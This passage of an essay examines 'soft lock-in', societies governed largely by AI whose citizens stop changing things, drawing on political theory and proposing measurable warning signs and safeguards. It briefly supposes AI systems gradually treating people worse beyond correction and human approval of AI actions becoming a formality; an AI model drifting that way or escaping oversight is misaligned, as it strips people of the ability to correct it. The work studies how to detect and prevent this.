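Pettit's argument applies less clearly if there is no doorkeeper. In his account, a dominator must know that they have the power to interfere. If a society is stuck only because everyone has forgotten how to run it, its members lack a capacity, but nobody dominates them. An AI system might be the doorkeeper, since Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of them. Kolodny's own concern is being another person's inferior, so it would apply to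 the system's owners but not to the system.

### Mill's two warnings

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) against paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. He held that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Soft lock-in needn't break this rule, because the AI systems could offer help that everyone was free to refuse.

But Mill also had doubts about help that involves no force. Like Tocqueville, he thought people needed practice in doing things for themselves, even if officials would do them better. He also warned against adding to the government's power unnecessarily. If the state employed all the ablest people, he argued, nobody outside it could criticise or check its work, and the danger would grow as the administration became more efficient. This closely resembles soft lock-in, with officials in place of AI.

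Mill's rule also restricts anyone who wants to rescue the contented. A reformer who shut down the AI systems to make people more independent would force adults to live differently for their own good. Mill would presumably have let the reformer argue, publish and set up a rival community, but not shut down the systems.

John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. He made an exception for people who try to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. A generation that handed all future decisions to AI would be doing something similar. It would also be deciding for its children, so its choice could count as harm to others.

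### How much better could things be?

The third premise, that better arrangements are possible, has been true of every society so far. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs. Often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. A society that had fixed its laws in 1700 might have kept slavery for ever.

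Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral catastrophes are happening today, including the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year. A future society might mistreat conscious AI systems in the same way. Every human citizen could still be content, in which case a survey of them wouldn't reveal the mistreatment.

They also argue that even a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and almost no animal suffering, might fall far short of the best attainable future. One reason is that a society's value may be the product of several factors. If a society scores 0.95 out of 1 on four of them, such as happiness and freedom, but 0.1 on a fifth, such as its treatment of digital minds, its average score is 0.78 but the product is only 0.08. Locking in such a society would forgo more than 90 per cent of the possible value, and its human members might never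 notice.

The other reason is scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a wonderful society that filled only our galaxy would achieve roughly one 20-billionth of what was possible.

Both reasons rest on disputed views about value. Someone who averages the five scores instead of multiplying them will think the society above is rather good. The argument from scale also has little to do with politics, since it implies that the main problem with Maria's country is its small size. And it applies only if the whole world is locked in, because if only some societies are, others could still do better.

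Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some implications seem wrong. In one of their illustrations, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future. That makes it no better than a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. They stress that calling a gamble more valuable doesn't mean anyone should take it. They also consider views on which value has an upper limit. The same utopia might then be worth 0.8, but they find most such views either implausible or just as demanding in other ways.

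The historical argument is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on any of this. If nearly every society has had serious faults that its members couldn't see, a society that can never change will probably keep some of its own.

### The case for standing still

A society that can change can also get worse. Voters can elect a tyrant, and MacAskill warns that values might drift until they are worthless. If life is already good, preventing decline could be worth more than the chance of improvement.

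Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safer option with a riskier one. The safer option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The riskier option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. The table gives the expected value of each under their three illustrative views, counting extinction as 0, a near-best future as 1 and the dystopia as the worst possible.

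| View of value | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Only the first view favours the riskier option. Someone who thinks the badness of a terrible future could far outweigh the goodness of the best one has a strong reason to settle for a pleasant future.

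But soft lock-in is safer only if the arrangements are good when they become fixed and stay good afterwards. If the AI systems slowly began to treat people worse, nobody could correct this. A society could get much of the protection by fixing only a few things, such as the basic rights that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention. MacAskill prefers to aim for "viatopia", his term for a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low and many futures remain possible.

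### A country where 98 per cent are satisfied

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people run largely by AI systems, 98 per cent say in surveys that they are satisfied. The state punishes nobody for dissent, and no law has changed for a century. Each view leads to a different verdict on whether this is a loss, and some further fact could change nearly all of these verdicts.

| View | Verdict | What would change it |
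|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Life there is good | People feel much less pleasure than their answers suggest |
| Desire theory | Life is good for most people | They would want something else if they knew the alternatives |
| Objective list | Unclear | Evidence of how much knowledge, friendship and achievement people have |
| Elster on adapted wishes | The survey proves little | People who have lived elsewhere freely choose to return |
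| Pettit on domination | Suspect, despite the lack of punishment | Citizens can still change the laws against the wishes of those in charge |
| Mill on paternalism | Nobody may force these people to change | The arrangement harms others, including children who can't undo it |
| MacAskill on the long run | Probably a great loss, if it is permanent and worldwide | Other societies remain free to do better |
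| The case for stability | Worth keeping | The laws protect a serious wrong, or change would carry little risk |

Pettit's verdict depends on whether the state can stop people leaving, treat similar people differently, or impose whatever laws it likes on everyone. A state that punishes nobody could still have any of these powers. A century without new laws could mean that nobody proposed any, or that every proposal went to consultation and got no further.

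The dissatisfied 2 per cent are a million people. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose a public decision should have good reason to blame bad luck and not ill will. The country might pass if a different million were unhappy each year, for example because they had recently been bereaved. It would probably fail if they were the same families in every generation, living beside the same waste plant. A hedonistic utilitarian might still approve, because the other 49 million were enjoying themselves.

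## Which early signs of soft lock-in could be measured?

A count of protests would be equally low whether people were content, frightened, resigned or no longer able to organise. Early warning of soft lock-in would require measurements that distinguish these cases while people can still act on the results.

### When nobody complains

The political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), argued that power can prevent people from having grievances in the first place. It can shape what they notice and want until they see the existing order as natural or beneficial, or can't imagine an alternative. Treating a lack of grievances as real agreement therefore rules out by definition the possibility that the agreement was manipulated.

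Other political scientists had already objected that nobody could study things that don't happen. Nelson Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and asked why an outsider should decide which of them matter. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people don't demand what a theory predicts, either power has stopped them or the theory is wrong, and a researcher can't tell which. Lukes accepted that the evidence would never be conclusive, but he thought researchers could gather some by finding out what people would otherwise have done and how somebody's action or inaction had prevented it.

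His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. The company hardly had to argue, because people expected it to object and so didn't raise the issue. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and one campaigner wished they had put up a fight. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

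Air pollution is an unusually easy case, as Lukes admits, because hardly anyone wants to breathe poison. It is much harder to say what comfortable citizens of an AI-governed society would want if their circumstances were different. But researchers can still use the same method, comparing what people ask for in two similar places that differ in who holds power.

In *Power and Powerlessness*, Lukes's student John Gaventa (1982) asked why people in a poor Appalachian mining valley seemed so quiet despite glaring inequality. He concluded that local elites had won the open disputes, kept other issues off the agenda and gradually taught people to feel powerless. This resignation can look like contentment from outside.

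A count of protests can also be low because the person counting didn't know where to look. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, describes widespread resistance in the region that most commentators overlook. In *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), he says he missed some of it in his earlier research.

### Discontent that stays hidden

In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability, but the monarchy fell 16 months later. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) notes that the revolution surprised even its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

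Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and penalties for what they say in public. If both considerations count equally and grow in a straight line, Kuran's model reduces to a simple rule. A person openly supports the opposition if

x + S > 1

where x is how strongly the person privately wants change, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people they expect to support the opposition openly.

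In a hypothetical country, 10 per cent of people have an x of 0.95, 60 per cent have 0.85 and 30 per cent have 0.2. If everyone expects 10 per cent to speak out, only the first group does, because the middle group's 0.85 plus 0.1 is less than 1. If a rumour then raises the expected share to 16 per cent, the middle group joins in. Open opposition jumps from 10 to 70 per cent, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

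In a second country, 10 per cent of people again have an x of 0.95, but everyone else has an x of 0.2. Open opposition there is also 10 per cent, but the same rumour has no effect. Before the rumour, nobody could have told the two countries apart by counting protests or public statements.

Kuran's examples are monarchies that punished their opponents, but his model doesn't require state coercion. Supporters of a cause also reward one another with company and a sense of importance, so people may hide an opinion just because their friends would find it strange. That could happen even where dissent is legal.

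### Five groups of indicators

If counting protests isn't enough, researchers could measure several things that wouldn't all change together by accident. Demand for change should fall when a government does its job well, so a fall is worrying only if people are also losing the capacity to change things. The table proposes indicators of demand, capacity and three other things that affect whether people could still get their way: leverage, exit and reversibility.

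| Group | What to count, and the source | Worrying direction | Innocent explanation | Records so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Complaints per 100 known faults, from ombudsmen and service logs | Down | Staff fix faults before anyone is affected | Long for complaints, almost none per fault |
| Demand | Turnout and petition signatures, from election offices and parliaments | Down for many years | Elections are one-sided and policies are popular | Long for turnout, short for online petitions |
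| Capacity | People who can run a key service without AI, from timed drills | Down | A smaller, better-trained team is enough | None |
| Capacity | Associations that meet and elect officers, from registers and surveys | Down | People organise informally instead | Long for trade unions, patchy for the rest |
| Leverage | Share of state revenue from taxes on citizens' work, from tax statistics | Down | The population is ageing, or the state taxes sales more | Long |
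| Exit | Changes of provider and emigration, from regulators and censuses | Down | People like what they have | Long but patchy for emigration, short for providers |
| Exit | Independent alternatives open to an ordinary customer, from test applications | Down | Weak providers have closed | None |
| Reversibility | Share of unpopular policies that governments change within five years, from polls and law books | Down | The policies work and opinion comes round | Partial, for a few countries |
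| Reversibility | AI systems that public bodies withdraw or replace, from contracts and public registers | Close to zero | The systems work well | None |

"None" means that no country appears to publish a regular national series. Statisticians have counted votes, taxes and union members for decades, but the missing series would show most directly whether people could manage without the AI systems or get rid of them.

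### Telling resignation from contentment

Complaint totals are hard to interpret on their own, particularly now that AI can write a complaint in minutes. Surveys can help by measuring whether people think complaining works. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, 68 per cent of people said voting influences what the government does. But only 31 per cent thought the political system was likely to let people like them have a say, and 39 per cent thought taking part in a public consultation had any influence. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* reports that about four in ten expect public services to respond to complaints and new ideas.

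A fall in complaints would more likely reflect contentment if more people came to believe that complaining works, and resignation if fewer did. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that people's views of how well governments respond have improved slightly since 2023, so its survey data show no sign that resignation is spreading. The record is short, though, because this is only the survey's third wave.

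These answers can't rule out soft lock-in, because people living under it might sincerely believe they have a say and never test that belief. The other groups of indicators matter for that reason.

### How fast could skills disappear?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a model of how people lose skills that they hand over to AI. A person's capability, H, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

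α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks the person delegates, α is how fast they learn by practising and β is how fast they forget. The first part is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second part is forgetting.

If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, someone who delegates half their tasks settles at a capability of about 0.90. This falls to 0.61 at 80 per cent delegation, 0.15 at 90 per cent and 0.01 at 95 per cent. Because most of the loss comes after delegation passes 80 per cent, a survey of skills could look reassuring until shortly before those skills collapsed. The share of work that people still do unaided would give an earlier warning.

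In Park and colleagues' simulations, the collapse comes when AI reaches roughly 85 per cent of expert ability, a level they calculate GPT-4 had already reached in 2023. Such a precise threshold deserves little confidence, because they estimated the speed of forgetting in each field from a single comparison. One of those comparisons comes from the colonoscopy study, in which the two groups of patients differed. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022. The general pattern is more plausible than the numbers, since people who never practise have no skills to build on.

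Only some citizens need to be able to run the tax office, but there have to be enough of them, the public has to be willing to trust them, and they can't all work for the company that supplies the AI. Counting the people who can do it in real drills would therefore be more useful than averaging test scores. Tests such as HumanAgencyBench could add evidence about whether AI systems help users think or do the thinking for them.

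### A late indicator and an ambiguous one

Tax records are the best long series on leverage, but they may reveal its loss too late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that by the time job losses show up in tax receipts, the damage to institutions may already be deep. A company can stop training junior staff years before it dismisses senior staff, who keep paying income tax until then. The number of trainees in each profession would therefore fall before tax receipts do.

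The share of tax revenue that comes from citizens' work can also fall because of a sensible policy. *Position* recommends that governments start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax would lower the share, so a protective measure would register as a bad sign. Analysts would need to know whether citizens' taxes had shrunk or only other taxes had grown.

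Exit rates can mislead in a similar way. A town may have three home-care companies, with hundreds of families moving between them each year. If all three use the same AI system to decide who gets care, a family that objects to its decisions cannot escape them by switching, even though the switching statistics would look healthy. An auditor could check for this by submitting the same test applications to every company and seeing whether the decisions ever differ.

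### Does anyone still change anything?

Surveys can easily measure whether people expect government to be able to change course. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, 39 per cent of people think a policy would probably change if most people opposed it, and 41 per cent think it probably wouldn't. Political scientists can compare these beliefs with what governments did by matching old opinion polls to later laws. If governments in a country changed, say, 40 per cent of unpopular policies in one decade and 5 per cent in the next, the drop could be an early sign of soft lock-in.

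*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring what fraction of actions an AI starts and how often people override it. The paper predicts that human approval will become a formality where organisations make AI easier to deploy without setting firmer limits. A low override rate could be a sign of this, but it could also mean that the AI is nearly always right. One way to find out is to plant errors and count how many the human reviewers catch. Catching 18 of 20 would be reassuring, while catching only 2 would suggest that they approve actions with little checking.

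### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

These indicators relate to two separate quantities, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls H_agency and Q_agency. H_agency is how much influence people have now. Q_agency is the probability that they will keep meaningful influence or regain it, given that some process is threatening it, so a low Q_agency means a high chance of permanent loss.

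A country under a two-year emergency government might have low H_agency but high Q_agency, because its courts, parties and election officials are waiting to resume work. In another country, voters might still get nearly everything they ask for, even though the government has closed its training college for officials and an AI supplier owns the only usable copy of the tax records. This second country has high H_agency but may have low Q_agency. It is the one that needs an early warning, yet it would score well on turnout, satisfaction and trust.

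As the paper points out, neither H_agency nor Q_agency can prove that a loss is irreversible. Turnout and complaints are mainly evidence about H_agency, while drills, independent alternatives and withdrawn systems are better evidence about Q_agency.

The decline may also be too slow for a single measurement to reveal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, small losses of human control could go unnoticed until people had given up their authority. It suggests that studies following the same systems over time might detect the loss earlier, once researchers define more clearly what to look for. The same would be true of tax offices and hospitals, so repeating drills in one office for ten years would show more than surveying a thousand offices once.

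### What people do when something breaks

Contentment and resignation look most alike in ordinary times, which is when indicators record what people do. A response test measures what they do when circumstances change. Lukes recommended watching "abnormal times", when power relaxes, as it did for the Czechs in 1968, and watching what people do with opportunities to escape a low position. In India, lower castes frequently rose by adopting the customs of the Brahmins, the highest caste, although this was forbidden in theory. Many Untouchables also converted to religions that promised equality. Yet outsiders often thought that Indians at the bottom of the caste system accepted it.

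When AI systems fail, the disruption will show how well people can manage without them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and some hospitals and airlines went back to pen and paper. The outage showed which of them could still work by hand. Regulators could require public services to record, after every serious failure, how long staff took to restore the service by hand, how many people complained, and whether anything changed afterwards.

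Researchers can also run experiments instead of waiting for a failure. They might help 1,000 randomly chosen households compare other providers, much as Chen and Yang encouraged Beijing students to read foreign news. If 250 of those households switched, compared with 30 in a similar group that got no help, many people had been staying out of habit or ignorance. If only 40 switched, most were probably satisfied, or the alternatives were no better. A government could make a benefit unconditional for a random group, as Finland did with its basic income, and see whether recipients became more willing to criticise the office that pays it.

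### Two towns with the same complaint rate

Alder and Birch are imaginary towns, each with 50,000 households. They have similar incomes and use the same AI system to bill people for heating. One winter, the same software fault adds 10 per cent to the bills of 4,000 households in each town.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in a normal year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Households with a wrong bill | 4,000 | 4,000 |
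| Affected households that complain within a month | 1,600 | 120 |
| Time before staff can produce correct bills by hand | 3 days | They never manage it |
| Council changes the supplier's contract within a year | Yes | No |

Before the fault, the complaint figures were no more worrying in one town than in the other. Afterwards, 40 per cent of affected households in Alder complained, but only 3 per cent in Birch.

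Interviews could help explain the difference. Suppose researchers interview 200 affected households in Birch that didn't complain, and 150 of them had noticed the error. If 90 of those thought a complaint would achieve nothing, 15 were afraid of trouble and 45 didn't mind paying a little extra, resignation was the main reason. If instead 130 of the 150 didn't mind, the people of Birch were mostly content. But the council would still have a problem, because its staff couldn't do the billing without the machine.

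A single fault is weak evidence, because Birch's residents might react very differently to a cancelled operation, and Alder might have had an energetic local newspaper that year. Researchers would want to compare several kinds of fault across many pairs of towns. Crenson similarly followed his comparison of two cities with interviews in 51 cities.

Deliberate tests also need limits. No researcher should disable a hospital's AI to see how patients react. Planned maintenance and announced drills are safer, though staff who know the date will prepare.

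### Most warnings would be false alarms

If few societies are drifting towards soft lock-in, even a fairly accurate set of indicators can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of societies are drifting, and the indicators detect 90 per cent of them but also flag 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 societies, the indicators would correctly flag 45 of the 50 that are drifting and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 that are not. Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or about 32 per cent, would be correct.

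A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct warnings and 10 of the 95 false ones, so roughly 81 per cent of the societies that both tests flagged would be drifting. But the errors might well have a common cause. An ageing population could reduce union membership, emigration and taxes on work all at once, and those three warnings would be little better evidence than one.

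Silence from this test would be more informative than an alarm. Of the 860 societies without a warning, only 5 would be drifting.

All these figures are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones, because researchers have no confirmed case of soft lock-in to test the indicators on. They could use past societies that stagnated, but Kuran warns that almost any theory can be made to explain a revolution after it has happened. An indicator chosen because it fits the revolutions of 1989 may do badly on the next case.

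A warning that is correct a third of the time can still be worth acting on if the response causes little disruption. It would justify a week of manual drills or an outside audit, but not switching off systems that people's medical care depends on.

### Officials can improve the numbers without improving anything

Once an indicator affects budgets or reputations, people will try to make it look better. Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 complaints a year and changes its decision in 300 cases. It then installs an AI assistant that talks to tenants before they can file a complaint, and counts only the complaints they still file. The next year it records 200 complaints and changes 60 decisions. The success rate is still 30 per cent and complaints have fallen by four-fifths, so the office can report an improvement. The assistant may have solved the other 800 problems or persuaded the tenants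 to give up, and an auditor would have to ask those tenants to find out which.

A government can just as easily display formal rights that have no effect. Sahoo argues that procedures for contesting AI decisions need maintenance, expert auditors and people with the standing to bring a challenge, all of which may be gone by the time anyone needs the procedures. A complaints channel is therefore poor evidence that complaints have any effect. A government could also inflate the reversibility figures by withdrawing a dozen trivial AI systems each year and never withdrawing an important one.

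An independent body could make the indicators harder to game by running unannounced drills, submitting test complaints with known answers, and changing some of the indicators from year to year. But changing indicators interrupts the long data series that would reveal a slow decline.

### Measuring dissent without exposing dissenters

Detailed information about discontent would be very useful to a government that wanted to prevent change. Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* describes how communist Bulgaria treated citizens' complaints as a "barometer of public opinion". Such information lets authoritarian governments deal with problems before they threaten the regime. Officials might use it to repair the heating, which is good for everyone, or to find the organisers, and an AI system that read every complaint could do both at once.

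People who suspect this will hide their opinions, as Kuran's model predicts, and the measurements will be wrong as well as dangerous. An old survey technique deals with part of the problem. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers "yes" if it lands heads, or truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell from a "yes" what that person thinks. Suppose the question is whether they want a different system of government, and 60 per cent say yes. The coin accounts for 50 points, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of the population want a different system. But the survey needs about six times as many people to be as precise as direct questions answered honestly.

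Where possible, it is better to measure institutions than people, because manual drills, tax tables and lists of withdrawn AI systems don't reveal anyone's political opinions. Those indicators could be public, while an independent body kept the opinion data and published only totals.

### Safeguards that don't have to wait for a warning

Each group of indicators suggests a precaution that is easy enough to take before anyone is sure there is a problem. For demand, an anonymised public register of complaints would let tenants see that their neighbours have the same damp walls. For capacity, staff could regularly run essential services by hand. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people who had to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI kept 92 per cent more capability than those who didn't. Sahoo would also require a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that do long-term work.

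Leverage is the hardest to protect, because no law can make a government depend on workers it doesn't need. A constitution could require the legislature to approve taxes and spending every year, including any revenue from AI, which would at least give voters' representatives something to withhold. Portable entitlements would support exit by letting people take their income, care and records to another provider without the first one's permission.

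To keep decisions reversible, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

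An expiry date on AI systems is useful only if parliament can realistically refuse to renew them. If refusing would leave the country without a tax office, parliament will always renew them, so drills in running the office manually would have to come before the vote.
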